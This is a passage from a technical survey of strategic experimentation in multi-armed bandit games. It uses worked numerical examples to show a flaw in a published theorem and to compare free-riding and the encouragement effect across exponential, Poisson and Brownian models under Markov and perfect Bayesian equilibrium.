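The mistake is in step 3. In a PBE, A's plan is optimal after every history, given A's expectation that B will follow the equilibrium plan from then on. A has no guarantee of a good payoff if B keeps doing something else. Rivals do have such a guarantee, because an equilibrium plan in a game of pure conflict protects the player using it against every opposing plan. Neutral players are not in pure conflict, so their equilibrium plans can fail to protect them.

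The one-try game shows this. The counterexample was calculated for this reference, and readers can check every step by hand. The theorem covers this game because it excludes only priors with no uncertainty. With s at 0.7, the game lies well inside the range from 0.449 to 0.811. Even the general bound on p\*, which is 0.569 here, puts it inside.

In the PBE where B is designated to go first, B gets exactly the solo payoff of 7.41 and A gets 7.729. If B switches as in step 2, using the old method until A tries, neither firm ever tries and both end up with 7. This happens because A's equilibrium plan is to wait for B. Each week A sees that B has held back, expects B to try this week instead, and waits again. A falls below the solo payoff even though its plan was optimal after every history, given what it expected of B. B loses 0.41 by switching, so there is no contradiction.

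The symmetric equilibrium, in which both firms get 7.41, fails the test in a different way. If B switches to waiting, A still tries eventually, so step 4 holds. B then copies A and earns more than A, so step 5 holds too. But B's expected payoff is still 7.41. B earns more than A only because A now always goes first, which lowers A's expected payoff to 7.231.

The theorem also fails for this kind of technique with other numbers. For any m and δ, the rivals' threshold in a one-try game is m(1 + δ)/(1 + δm). A neutral firm prefers watching to trying at the same time as its neighbour exactly when s is above this threshold, and a designated first mover prefers trying now to trying later exactly when s is below g. So the equilibrium with a designated first mover exists at every s in the theorem's range. Since no Nash equilibrium of a one-try game gives both firms more than the solo payoff, the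 theorem's conclusion is false in that range for every PBE, not only those described.

The version of the theorem for games with a known last week uses the same step and fails in the same way. With 50 weeks, no discounting and s = 0.7, a designated first mover earns the solo payoff of 39.01, and its neighbour earns 39.32.

### What remains of the theorem

The first part is unaffected, and players still get at least the solo payoff in every Nash equilibrium. The separate result that neutral players eventually settle on the same arm doesn't depend on the faulty step either.

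A weaker form of the second part also holds. Suppose that, in some equilibrium, A's plan guarantees A at least the solo payoff against every plan B might adopt, including plans B has no reason to use. Step 3 is then true by assumption, the remaining steps follow, and B strictly gains. PBE alone does not guarantee that A's plan has this property. In the one-try game with s in the theorem's range, there is no PBE in which both firms' plans have it.

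Brânzei and Peres conclude from the second part that the players' choices differ with positive probability in every PBE. They contrast this with their Nash equilibrium, described earlier, in which threats keep the players' choices identical. The corollary is true for s between p\* and g, but it needs a different proof, and the contrast with Nash equilibrium is narrower than they suggest.

If the prior gives some weight to success rates strictly between 0 and 1, A may get a sound batch and B a cracked one after the same first choice. Their choices are then certain to match only if neither firm reacts to its own results. When s is above m, a plan that ignores results earns at most s a week, which is less than the solo payoff. So identical play is impossible even in a Nash equilibrium. The contrast holds only where both firms are sure to get the same result, as in the one-try game.

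### Priors that leave something to learn

The theorem fails in the one-try game, where a single batch settles everything, but it can also fail when a technique leaves some doubt.

Suppose a good technique gives a sound batch 90% of the time and a bad one never does. The chance that the technique is good is again 0.3, δ is 0.9, and s is now 0.6. A sound batch proves the technique good, while a cracked one lowers the chance from 0.3 to 0.041, at which point a lone firm gives up. The solo payoff is 6.399, compared with 6 for never trying. The index is 0.716 and the bound on p\* is 0.505, so s is within the theorem's range.

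Suppose A is designated to move first. A tries the technique once, keeps it after a sound batch and drops it after a cracked one, while B watches and copies. B gets 6.656 by waiting and about 6.465 by trying in the same week as A, so B waits. If A's batch cracks, both firms return to the old method for good. Another try would lower expected earnings that week by 0.563, and even learning the technique's quality for certain would add only about 0.11 afterwards, so neither firm has a reason to try again. These strategies form a PBE, and A gets exactly the solo payoff. A cracked batch leaves A unsure of the technique's quality, but A never gets evidence from B that would change its mind.

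Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, study games of this kind in which a risky arm yields payoffs only if it is good. They find that players experiment at least as much in equilibrium when outcomes are hidden as when they are public. A's position in the example shows why this result about the amount of experimentation does not by itself settle who gains.

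The claim remains open for priors under which no run of results is conclusive in either direction. These include the uniform prior and any prior that allows only two success rates, one on each side of s and both strictly between 0 and 1. Under such priors, the firm that goes first may later benefit from its neighbour. For example, A might have an early success that leads B to join in, then drop the technique after a run of cracked batches even though it is in fact good. If B's batches go well and B stays, A has a reason to come back, which a lone firm would never have.

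This makes a strict gain plausible for such priors but doesn't prove it. A proof would have to show that, in every PBE, the follower joins and the first mover then learns something useful from the follower's choices. This is hard to show for histories that begin with an unexpected move. If B was supposed to go first and A does so instead, how B interprets A's later persistence depends on beliefs that PBE leaves partly free. A proof might therefore need the stricter conditions that sequential equilibrium places on beliefs.

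Even if the claim holds for these priors, the gain may be very small for one of the players. A firm that tries this week earns m now and, at the very best, acts with full knowledge of the technique from next week on. Call the value of that U:

U = m + δE[max(s, θ)]/(1 − δ),

where θ is the technique's true success rate. If s is between m and g, no Nash equilibrium gives both firms more than U, by the same argument as in the one-try game.

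For example, a technique might have a 0.3 chance of being good, and succeed 99% of the time if it is good and 1% if it is bad. With s = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, U is 7.387 and the solo payoff is at least 7.336. So in every equilibrium, at least one firm gains at most about 0.05, or less than 1%, from having a neighbour to watch.

A payment to the first mover could change this. Brânzei and Peres ask, without answering, whether a patent would lead to more experimentation. They suggest it could take the form of a royalty, where a firm that copies pays the firm that tried first a share of what it earns from the technique. In the one-try game with s at 0.7, suppose the royalty is 10% and never expires. B expects to earn 2.43 from the technique after copying A, so it expects to pay A 0.243. A's payoff rises from 7.41 to 7.653, B's falls from 7.729 to 7.486, and both firms now do better than they would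 alone. B still prefers waiting to trying at the same time as A, but going first now has the higher payoff, so the firms no longer have a reason to hold out for the other to move.

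## Public outcomes, when one success proves the option good

When players can see each other's rewards, they no longer have to guess a neighbour's results from the neighbour's choices. The remaining question is who will give up immediate reward to experiment. Economists have mostly studied this with the exponential bandit, a model from *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004). In this model, a good risky arm produces successes at random times, a bad one never produces any, and everybody sees every choice and result. A single success therefore proves the arm good, and each failure makes all the players a little more pessimistic.

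One of Keller and colleagues' examples is a new drug that either works well or does nothing. Health authorities in different places decide how many patients should get it, and the first cure anywhere proves to all of them that the drug works.

### When to give up

The model is easiest to follow in separate rounds. Payoffs are measured relative to the safe arm, so the safe arm counts as zero and each try of the risky arm subtracts c, the safe payoff the player gives up. A good arm yields a prize m with probability λ on each try, so its expected net value per round is v = λm − c > 0. A failure lowers the belief that the arm is good from p to p(1 − λ)/(1 − pλ).

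A lone player who is about to give up compares stopping now with making one last try. The try earns pλm − c on average. With probability pλ it succeeds, and the player then collects v in every later round, which is worth δv/(1 − δ). The solo cutoff p_1 is the belief at which these add up to zero:

p_1 = c(1 − δ) / [c(1 − δ) + v(1 − δ(1 − λ))].

For example, let λ be 0.5, m be 4, c be 1 and δ be 0.9, so that v is 1 and p_1 is 0.1/0.65, or about 0.154. If the players start with a belief of 0.5, successive failures lower it to 0.333, 0.2, 0.111 and 0.059. A lone player stops after three failures.

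Renault and colleagues add a second player and have the two take turns, each moving once per round. A planner maximizing their joint payoff faces the same problem as a single player who moves twice as often and discounts by √δ between moves. The joint cutoff p_2 therefore comes from the same formula with √δ in place of δ. It is about 0.089, so the planner stops after four failures.

At a belief of 0.111, the fourth try succeeds with probability 1/18 and has an average immediate loss of 0.778. A success would be worth 9 to the player who made the try and about 18.5 to the two players together. Averaged over the chance of success, that is 0.5 for the player, which is less than the loss, and 1.03 for the two together, which is more.

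### Why a second player adds no tries

Renault and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium of this game, if every try fails, the players together make exactly as many tries as a solo player would. The proof excludes priors from which a run of failures leads exactly to p_1. Here the total is three, however the players divide the tries and whatever threats they make.

There is no fourth try. If it failed, the belief would fall to 0.059, too low for another try to be worthwhile even if that try were certain to reveal the truth. The fourth try would therefore be the last, and after it failed the player would learn nothing more from anyone. That player has the same expected payoff from trying as a lone player would, so the belief must be at least p_1 for the try to be worthwhile. The belief before the fourth try is 0.111, which is below p_1, and the player would lose 0.278 on average by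 trying.

The players also cannot stop early in equilibrium. If they had stopped, or almost certainly stopped, after two failures, each would expect almost nothing from the rest of the game. But a lone player with a belief of 0.2 can expect −0.6 + 0.9 = 0.3 by making one more try, so either player would do better by trying again.

A second player therefore does not reduce the risk of abandoning a good arm. A good arm fails three times in a row with probability 1/8, whether there is one player or two. The planner would try a fourth time, which would lower the risk to 1/16.

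### Who makes the last try

The theorem does not determine who makes the tries or when. Suppose the players start with a belief of 0.2, so that only one try is worthwhile, and A has the first move.

It is not an equilibrium for each player to try on its turn whenever the belief is above p_1. If A skips its turn, B will try half a round later, and A can expect 0.9 from watching instead of 0.3 from trying.

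The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In each, one player makes the try while the other waits, as in the tile firms' one-try game. If A makes it, A gets the solo payoff of 0.3 and B gets 1.0, counted from B's first turn. If B makes it, B gets 0.3 and A gets 0.9.

In a third equilibrium, the player whose turn it is tries with the same probability each time until somebody has tried. Trying is worth 0.3, while waiting is worth 0.9 if the other player tries next and 0.27 if the other player also waits, so the probability that leaves both players indifferent is 1/21. On average, it takes 21 turns, or more than ten rounds, for anybody to try. A gets 0.3 again, while B gets 0.333 because A might try before B has had a turn.

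Since A is indifferent in that equilibrium, A's chance of trying on the first turn can be anywhere between 0 and 1 without changing the rest of the equilibrium. B's payoff then ranges from 0.3 to 1.0, while A's stays at 0.3. When B's payoff is 0.3, neither player gains anything from the other.

When only one try is worthwhile, the players cannot both gain in any equilibrium of the alternating game. The first player to try with positive probability learns nothing from the other before or after that turn, so that player's payoff cannot exceed 0.3.

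### Three tries to share

With a starting belief of 0.5, the two players have three tries to divide between them, and the result changes. A player whose first try fails can still benefit from the other player's success.

Suppose A is due to make the first and third tries and B the second, and each waits while the other is due. If A skips the third try, B does not step in, so A only postpones a payoff of 0.3 by a round. B gets 1.917 by making the second try on time and 1.725 by putting it off. The player who is not due does at least as well by waiting. For example, B can expect 0.9 from watching the third try and only 0.3 from making it. These strategies form both a Markov perfect equilibrium and a PBE. Renault and colleagues show that, in general, there is an equilibrium in which the tries follow one another without delay.

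The table gives the payoffs, each counted from the player's own first turn.

| Starting belief 0.5 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Each player alone | 3.189 | 3.189 |
| A makes all three tries | 3.189 | 4.131 |
| Symmetric equilibrium, with randomising | 3.313 | 3.563 |
| A, B and A try in turn | 3.544 | 3.938 |
| Planner: A, B, A and B try in turn | 3.797 | 3.797 |

Every row between the first and the last describes an equilibrium. Both players strictly gain in two of them, but A gains nothing if A makes every try. A has no reason to leave the first try to B, because at a belief of 0.5 a try covers its cost on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, the first try happens immediately, but the player on the move tries with probability 0.315 after one failure and 0.048 after two. This delay accounts for most of what the players lose compared with taking turns.

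B would refuse the planner's fourth try. It would raise A's expected payoff by 0.253 and lower B's by 0.141.

### Choosing at the same moment

In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack, 2012), both players choose simultaneously in each round. If a lone player would make K tries, the two players make K − 1, K or K + 1 tries in total in any Nash equilibrium. The total can be K − 1 only when a run of failures leads exactly to p_1. It is K + 1 when both players make the final try in the same round.

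That extra try can be good for both. With the same numbers and a starting belief of 0.25, a lone player would try once and expect 0.625. If both try together, each makes one try but sees two independent results, and each expects 1.188. Holding back while the other tries is worth only 1.125, so neither wants to hold back. At a belief of 0.2, however, trying alongside the other player is worth 0.75 and holding back is worth 0.9, so each again waits for the other. Heidhues and colleagues note that the players may then fight a war of attrition over the final try.

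Two players can therefore both gain even when one try would have been enough for either, unlike the tile firms in the one-try game, whose batches always turned out alike.

The theorem covers every Nash equilibrium, so even equilibria that punish a player for skipping a turn can add at most this one try. The published version, Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015), finds that experimentation still stops at the solo cutoff when players can coordinate through a mediator.

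### The same game in continuous time

Keller and colleagues' own model has no rounds. Each player has one unit of effort per unit of time and can divide it between the arms. If the players together put K units into the risky arm and nobody succeeds, the belief falls at the rate λKp(1 − p). The safe arm pays s, a good risky arm yields successes at rate λ worth m each on average, and r is the discount rate. The solo cutoff becomes

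p_1 = rs / [rs + (λm − s)(r + λ)],

and the joint cutoff for N players is the same with Nλ in place of the last λ. With s = 1, λ = 0.5, m = 4 and r = 0.1, p_1 is 0.143 and p_2 is 0.083.

If nobody succeeds, the total amount of experimentation depends only on the beliefs at which the players start and stop, not on how fast they experiment. Moving from a belief of 0.3 down to p_1 takes 1.89 units of effort. A good arm has a 39% chance of producing no success during that effort, compared with 21% if the players continue to p_2.

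The game has exactly one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium. If all the players used the risky arm at beliefs just above p_1, each would rather leave it to the others, and if none did, each would want to start. So over a range of beliefs, they split their effort between the arms in a proportion that leaves everyone indifferent. In the two-player example, both put all their effort into the risky arm when their belief is above about 0.40. At 0.3, each puts in only 22%, so together they experiment less than half as fast as one player would alone.

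The cutoff belief at which players stop experimenting is p_1, however many players there are. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, point out that effort shrinks as the belief approaches this cutoff, so the players reach it only in the limit, whereas a lone player reaches it in finite time.

Keller and colleagues explain why the encouragement effect is missing. A would experiment below p_1 to encourage B only if A's experiment made B more likely to experiment later and B's later results were useful to A. But only a success would lead B to experiment, and after a success A already knows that the arm is good. A failure moves the belief further below the point at which B would experiment.

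The players still do better than they would alone, because they share the cost of experimenting, but the gain can be very small. At a belief of 0.3, a lone player expects an average of 1.083 per unit of time and each player in the symmetric equilibrium expects 1.088, while a planner could get 1.145 for each. Adding players does not raise the equilibrium payoff at that belief, because each player experiments less when there are more of them. Keller and colleagues show that this holds wherever players divide their effort.

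### Why taking turns does better

Keller and colleagues also study equilibria in which each player uses only one arm at a time. As long as the players change roles a finite number of times, some player is the last to experiment and stops at p_1, for the same reason as in the game with rounds. The total amount of experimentation is the same as in the symmetric equilibrium, but the players complete it faster. At beliefs just above p_1, one player always works at full effort, whereas in the symmetric equilibrium the combined effort falls towards zero.

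In the example with a starting belief of 0.3, one player may do all the experimenting until the belief falls to p_1. That player gets the solo payoff of 1.083 and the watcher gets 1.170, for an average of 1.126. If they switch roles often enough, each gets close to 1.126, compared with 1.088 in the symmetric equilibrium. Keller and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of this type, including the most unequal one, has a higher average payoff than the symmetric equilibrium at every belief where players in the symmetric equilibrium divide their effort. With frequent switching, every player is better off than in the symmetric equilibrium, except at beliefs very close to p_1.

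When players are more confident that the option is good, dividing the experimentation more fairly also speeds it up. A player who expects to do well later is more willing to experiment now, so when the players' payoffs are closer together, both keep experimenting at the same time for longer.

Keller and colleagues show that there is no equilibrium in which one player drops out early and watches the other finish. In an earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003) explain that the players disagree about how soon the last stretch, when only one of them experiments, should come. The player who will have to experiment alone prefers to wait, while the one who will watch is willing to experiment to bring that stretch closer. So they must change places at least once as their belief that the option is good falls.

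In the most unequal equilibrium of the example, both players experiment while the belief is above 0.405. One player then experiments alone until the belief falls to 0.377, and the other takes over until it falls to p_1. This switch is enough to make both players strictly better off than in the single-player problem if the initial belief is high enough. At a belief of 0.4, the player who experiments last expects 1.183, compared with 1.179 in the single-player problem. Below 0.377, that player gets only the single-player payoff.

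Continuous time also allows an equilibrium in which the players switch who experiments infinitely often before they stop. Each turn is shorter than the one before, and no player ever has a last turn, so the argument about the last experimenter no longer applies. The players can then continue below p_1 and come as close as they like to the planner's cutoff. A player who skips a turn is worse off because the belief stops falling, and the other player starts experimenting only when the belief has fallen far enough. In the equilibria that Keller and colleagues construct, a player about to begin a turn below p_1 expects exactly s, as a lone player would. That player's expected payoff then rises even as failures accumulate, because the other player's turn is getting closer.

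Even these equilibria are inefficient. Below p_1 only one player works at a time, whereas a planner would have both work. Keller and colleagues prove that no Markov perfect equilibrium of the game is efficient, because near the joint cutoff a try benefits the group on balance but not the player who makes it.

### Public successes, hidden effort

In the earlier games, every player could see who was experimenting. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) studies partners who cannot see each other's effort. Hörner and Skrzypacz give the example of co-authors in different places who share a folder. If one of them solves the problem, the solution appears in the folder, but nobody can tell how hard the others are working. Unlike in the earlier games, the first success ends the project and gives every partner the same benefit, m. Each partner bears the cost of their own effort, c per unit.

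A partner can work now or a little later. Waiting delays the expected net benefit of the work, pλm − c, at a cost of r(pλm − c) per unit of time. But the other partner may succeed in the meantime, which would save the cost of the work altogether. If e is the other partner's effort, this happens at rate pλe and saves c. The partners are indifferent when

r(pλm − c) = pλec.

With λ = 0.5, m = 4, c = 1 and r = 0.1, and a belief of 0.8 that the problem can be solved, each partner's initial effort e is 0.15. Someone working alone would put in full effort for 2.8 units of time, until the belief had fallen to 0.5, where pλm equals c. Two partners together put in only 0.3 at the start. Bonatti and Hörner found that the partners' effort shrinks as they become more pessimistic but never stops while the problem remains unsolved.

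Bonatti and Hörner show that the expected delay grows with the number of partners. The condition fixes the combined effort of a partner's colleagues, so in a team of three each puts in 0.075, for a total of 0.225, and in a very large team the total approaches 0.15. Each partner is still better off than alone, mainly because everyone receives the payoff from a colleague's success. In the earlier games, a colleague's success helped only by showing that the arm was good.

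A deadline reduces the delay, since partners can no longer put off their work indefinitely. Better monitoring can make things worse. Suppose A slacks off for a week and nothing is solved. If B can see that A did little, the lack of success is only weak evidence against the project, so B stays more optimistic than if A had worked, and works harder afterward. If B cannot see A's effort, B assumes that A worked as planned and becomes as pessimistic as if A had. Slacking is therefore more attractive when others can see it. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that the partners work harder when effort is hidden, and Bonatti and Hörner (2016), in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, add that the Markov equilibrium with visible effort is worse than the equilibrium with hidden effort.

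The 2016 paper also shows that this depends on the news being good. In its model, a bad technology causes occasional public breakdowns, a good one causes none, and each player gets only their own payoffs. A period without a breakdown is encouraging, and more so if people were using the technology. A player who visibly holds back therefore leaves the others more pessimistic, and they experiment less. This discourages free-riding, so with bad news players do better when they can see one another's actions.

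## Public outcomes with gradual news: whether free-riding depends on the equilibrium concept

A new technique usually earns only a little more or a little less than the old one, and random fluctuations hide the difference for a long time, so a single success rarely proves that the technique works. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, studied how players experiment under these conditions when they all see one another's choices and earnings. The risky arm's earnings fluctuate at random around a trend (Brownian motion with drift), and only the trend depends on whether the arm is good.

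Two conclusions from the exponential bandit, where the first success resolves the uncertainty, change when news arrives gradually. Players keep experimenting at beliefs where a lone player would stop, and how much they free-ride depends heavily on whether the equilibrium concept lets them react to one another's past behaviour.

### Learning from a noisy trend

Suppose the tile firms' usual method earns exactly 1 a week. The new technique earns an average of 1.5 a week if it is good and 0.5 if it is bad, with a weekly standard deviation of 5 in either case. After a firm has tried it for 100 weeks, the average of its weekly results still has a standard deviation of 0.5, half the difference in mean weekly earnings between a good technique and a bad one. The discount rate r is 0.04 a week, so a payoff a year away is worth about an eighth as much as the same payoff today.

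Hörner and colleagues give a formula for the belief at which N cooperating players should stop. If a good arm pays H on average, a bad one pays L, and σ is the standard deviation, the cutoff is

μ(s − L) / [(μ + 1)(H − s) + μ(s − L)],

where μ is the positive solution of μ(μ + 1) = 2rσ² / [N(H − L)²]. For one firm μ is 1, and the solo cutoff p_1 is 1/3. For two firms μ is 0.618, and the joint cutoff p_2 is 0.276. Both are below 0.5, the belief at which the two methods earn the same on average.

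Bolton and Harris looked for Markov perfect equilibria (MPE), in which choices depend only on the shared belief. In the symmetric one, each firm splits its effort between the methods over a middle range of beliefs. Solving the equilibrium conditions for the tile firms shows strong free-riding. At a belief of 0.4, a lone firm would put all its effort into the new technique, but each of the two firms puts in only 21%, because it can also learn from the other's results. However, the two firms don't stop using the new technique until the belief falls to 0.317, below the solo cutoff of 0.333.

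This extra persistence is the encouragement effect. At a belief of 0.325, A loses more from a try than A's own information is worth, but a good run would lead B to put in more effort, and A would then learn from B's results sooner.

In this example the effect is very weak. At a belief of 0.325, each firm puts less than 0.2% of its effort into the technique, and effort shrinks so fast below that that the belief never reaches 0.317. At a belief of 0.4, a lone firm expects an average of 1.013 a week, each firm in the symmetric equilibrium expects 1.021, and a planner could get 1.031 for each. Both firms gain from having a neighbour, but by less than half as much as they could.

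### Successes that only suggest a good arm

Bolton and Harris found the encouragement effect in one particular equilibrium. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, asked when it must appear. In their model, successes arrive one at a time, as in the exponential bandit, but a bad arm also produces them, at a rate λ_0 lower than the good arm's rate λ_1. Each success multiplies the odds that the arm is good by λ_1/λ_0, and the belief then drifts down until the next success.

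Encouragement still requires that one player's experiment make others more likely to experiment later, and that their results then be useful to that player. The second condition fails when successes are conclusive, as in the exponential bandit. Keller and Rady point out that it also fails in a version of the Brownian game without discounting, because players' best choices there do not depend on what they expect to earn later.

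When successes are only suggestive, both conditions hold, and Keller and Rady prove that in every MPE somebody experiments at beliefs below p_1. Suppose everybody stopped at p_1. A lone player is indifferent there, because the chance of a success just makes up for what the player gives up by experimenting. But a success is worth more when there are other players, because it leads them to experiment too while the arm's quality is still in doubt. So a player at p_1 would do better to continue.

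An example with five players shows the size of the effect. The safe arm yields 1, a success is worth 1.5, λ_1 is 1, λ_0 is 0.2 and r is 1. The solo cutoff is 0.455, and a player who tries the risky arm there gives up 0.154 per unit of time. A success raises the belief to 0.81, where a lone player expects 1.273, or 0.273 more than the safe arm yields. Successes arrive at rate 0.564, so the expected gain is 0.564 × 0.273 = 0.154, which equals the loss. With four others who will join in, the expected payoff after a success is about 1.29, so the gain slightly exceeds the loss. In the symmetric MPE the players therefore continue past the solo cutoff, but only to 0.450, while a planner would have all five continue to 0.270.

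### Why the players cannot all follow a simple stopping rule

The planner experiments at full effort above a cutoff and stops below it. Keller and Rady show that no Markov perfect equilibrium has every player using such a rule, even if their cutoffs differ.

Suppose there are two players, and let c be the immediate loss from a try and b the value to a player of the information it yields. A player who watches the other experiment expects s + b, and wants to join in only if b > c, that is, only if this expected payoff exceeds s + c. Suppose A's cutoff is lower than B's. At the belief where B switches, B expects exactly s + c. A expects less, because A will go on bearing the loss from tries that B only watches. A would therefore rather drop out as soon as B joins in, so unequal cutoffs fail. Equal cutoffs also fail, because just above a shared cutoff both players expect hardly more than s, and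 each would prefer to watch.

The symmetric equilibrium avoids this by having every player divide their effort. Taking turns is faster, as in the exponential bandit. Keller and Rady construct equilibria in which one player at a time works at full effort over a range of low beliefs, and the players switch at agreed beliefs. Experimentation continues to a lower belief than in the symmetric equilibrium, and average payoffs are higher at every belief where anybody experiments.

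Players gain less from slacking when they take turns. In the symmetric equilibrium, slacking slows the decline of the belief, and the others work harder at higher beliefs, so they make up for some of the missing effort. When the players take turns, the belief doesn't change while the player on duty slacks, and nobody else takes over until it falls.

If players switch turns often enough, each does better than in the symmetric equilibrium. In the exponential bandit with a finite number of turns, this was not true at beliefs just above p_1, where the last player to experiment bore the whole cost. Here, the encouragement effect leads the last experimenter to continue at lower beliefs.

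There may be no single best way to arrange the turns. Keller and Rady calculated a series of two-player equilibria, each giving the last experimenter a larger payoff after a success than the one before. As this payoff grows, that player keeps experimenting down to a lower belief, but the other player becomes less willing to experiment when the belief is high. Average payoffs rise at pessimistic beliefs and fall at optimistic ones.

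### Plans that react to behaviour

These equilibria are inefficient, as any MPE must be, for the same reason as in the exponential bandit. Close to the joint cutoff, the information from a try is worth, to the player who makes it, only about 1/N of the payoff they give up, and in an MPE the other players cannot reward a player for trying or punish one for not trying.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) allows such rewards and punishments. Theorists nevertheless kept to MPE, largely because PBE is hard to define when players can act at any instant and see each other's actions. Checking for a PBE means comparing what a player earns by following a plan with what the player earns by departing from it. The plans therefore have to determine what happens after every history, which they may not do in continuous time.

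Kamada and Rao (2023), in *Strategies in Stochastic Continuous-Time Games*, give two examples. In the first, each player plans to move at time 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, provided nobody has moved before. Somebody must move by time 1, since otherwise everybody would move then. But none of these times can be the first move, because the players should already have moved at an earlier one, so no course of events fits the plans. In the second example, each player moves at one of these times only if another player moved at all the earlier ones. These plans are consistent both with everybody moving every time and with nobody ever moving.

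These puzzles arise because players can react instantly. Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, proposed treating continuous time as rounds on an infinitely fine grid, and allowing only strategies that lead to the same outcome whichever sequence of grids is used to approximate continuous time. Markov strategies avoid most of these puzzles if they depend on the belief in a sufficiently regular way. As a result, reward and punishment became central to the theory of games with rounds but were missing from the theory of games without them, which Hörner, Klein and Rady (2018), in *Strongly Symmetric Equilibria in Bandit Games*, call "a troubling disconnect".

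In their later paper, Hörner and colleagues let players change arms only at times 0, Δ, 2Δ and so on, while earnings and news continue to arrive in between. They define PBE for this game in the usual way and study what happens as Δ shrinks towards zero.

### A punishment that falls on everyone

In a strongly symmetric equilibrium, all players act alike, even after one of them has deviated. If the plan after a deviation is to stop experimenting, everyone stops, including the player who deviated.

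The equilibria that Hörner and colleagues construct for gradual news have two modes. In normal mode, everybody experiments as long as the belief is above a low cutoff. If one player departs, the game moves into punishment mode, in which everybody uses the safe arm unless the belief is close to 1. A departure in punishment mode prolongs the punishment. If everybody complies, a public random draw after each period determines whether they return to normal mode.

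Suppose the belief is just above the joint cutoff p_2, both tile firms are supposed to try the technique, and A holds back. B can credibly stop in response if the belief is still below the solo cutoff p_1 at the end of the period. Neither firm wants to experiment alone at such beliefs, so if each expects the other to stop for good, both will stop. A therefore ends all further experimentation by holding back. A chooses between paying c for its share of both firms' tries and getting no further tries, which is the same choice a planner faces on behalf of each firm. So A has no reason to hold back when a planner would continue.

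But B was experimenting in the period when A held back, and B's results might raise the belief above p_1, where A would want to experiment even alone. A is then guaranteed at least the solo payoff, so the threat deters A much less. The credibility of the harshest punishment therefore depends on how far good news can raise the belief in one period.

### How the type of news matters

With a noisy trend, the belief moves in small steps. Starting from the joint cutoff of 0.276, one week of B's results has about an 8% chance of lifting the belief past 0.333. If the firms can change methods every day, one day's results have less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so.

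The incentive to experiment also grows relative to the cost as periods shorten. If Δ is divided by 100, so is the amount a firm saves by holding back for one period. But the typical movement in the belief is divided only by 10, and the belief is about as likely to rise as to fall. Just above the normal-mode cutoff, a firm that complies therefore has a good chance of reaching beliefs where joint experimentation is worthwhile, however short the period, and it would lose this chance by holding back. Hörner and colleagues prove that, as Δ shrinks, players can keep experimenting at full effort down to any cutoff above p_2. The best PBE payoff then approaches the planner's. For the tile firms at a belief of 0.4, that limit is 1.031 each, compared with 1.021 in the symmetric MPE.

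When news comes only as separate successes, most short periods bring none. Near the cutoff, a period without a success takes the belief below it, and everybody stops whether or not somebody held back. The punishment therefore matters only if a success arrives. The chance of that is proportional to the period length Δ, as is the cost of trying, so shortening the periods no longer makes the punishment outweigh the cost.

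Full efficiency then depends on whether a success at p_2 leaves the belief at or below p_1. If it does, the players can still stop for good after a lapse, and the best PBE is again efficient in the limit. For example, with five players, λ_1 = 4, λ_0 = 2, successes worth 1/3, s = 1 and r = 1, the joint cutoff is 0.176. A success there raises the belief only to 0.299, below the solo cutoff of 0.333.

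In the earlier example with λ_1 = 1 and λ_0 = 0.2, a success at the joint cutoff of 0.270 raises the belief to 0.65, well above the solo cutoff of 0.455. The best equilibrium stops at 0.399, between the two cutoffs. At that belief, a try costs 0.22 per unit of time. If all five players try, successes arrive at rate 2.60, and each raises a player's expected payoff by 0.270. If one player holds back, the others' successes arrive at rate 2.08, and that player can secure only the solo gain of 0.231 from each. Holding back therefore loses 2.60 × 0.270 − 2.08 × 0.231, or about 0.22, which equals the cost saved.

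More players make cooperation easier when successes are inconclusive, because each player stands to lose more experimentation by others. In this example, 15 players would be enough for full efficiency. With N players, efficiency requires λ_0 to exceed λ_1/N, and successes to be frequent enough relative to the discount rate.

Players can punish one another least when successes are conclusive. After a success, everybody uses the risky arm forever, whatever anyone did before, so even in a PBE nobody experiments below p_1. Keller and colleagues' equilibria, in which players switch infinitely often below p_1, therefore have no counterpart in the game with periods, however short the periods are.

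PBE still improves on the symmetric MPE here because players can experiment faster. Hörner and colleagues show that all players can experiment at full effort until the belief is almost down to p_1. Very close to p_1 they must randomise, and there are two symmetric ways to do so, with different payoffs. Players continue with the better one if everyone has experimented at full effort and the worse one if anyone has not, which is enough to keep them all at full effort at higher beliefs. In the earlier two-player example with a belief of 0.3, each player gets close to 1.131, compared with 1.088 in the symmetric MPE and an average of 1.126 from taking turns.

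The table gives the belief at which experimentation stops in each example. The figures for the best PBE are limits as the periods become very short.

| News | Players | Alone | Symmetric MPE | Best PBE | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy trend | 2 | 0.333 | 0.317 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Successes, rates 4 and 2 | 5 | 0.333 | 0.315 | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| Successes, rates 1 and 0.2 | 5 | 0.455 | 0.450 | 0.399 | 0.270 |
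| Conclusive successes, rates 0.5 and 0 | 2 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.083 |

Hörner and colleagues conclude that the well-known conflict between free-riding and encouragement comes from using Markov perfect equilibrium, not from the bandit problem itself. This is right for a noisy trend, at least when periods are short, but only partly right for conclusive successes, because players then give up too early under either equilibrium concept.

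### The worst equilibrium

The same threats that support efficient equilibria also support very poor ones. Hörner and colleagues prove, for every type of news in the model, that the lowest average PBE payoff approaches the solo payoff as periods shrink. Because no player can get less than the solo payoff in equilibrium, every player's payoff in the worst equilibria must also be close to it.

In the worst equilibrium, play starts in punishment mode. At a belief of 0.4, both tile firms use the old method and earn 1 a week, although either would try the new technique if it were alone. They wait because they expect to start experimenting together later, at a date set by the public random draw. Joint experimentation is worth 1.031, and the wait must average about 38 weeks to reduce the firms' expected payoff to the solo payoff of 1.013. A firm that started earlier on its own would get no help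 from the other and could also expect no more than 1.013.

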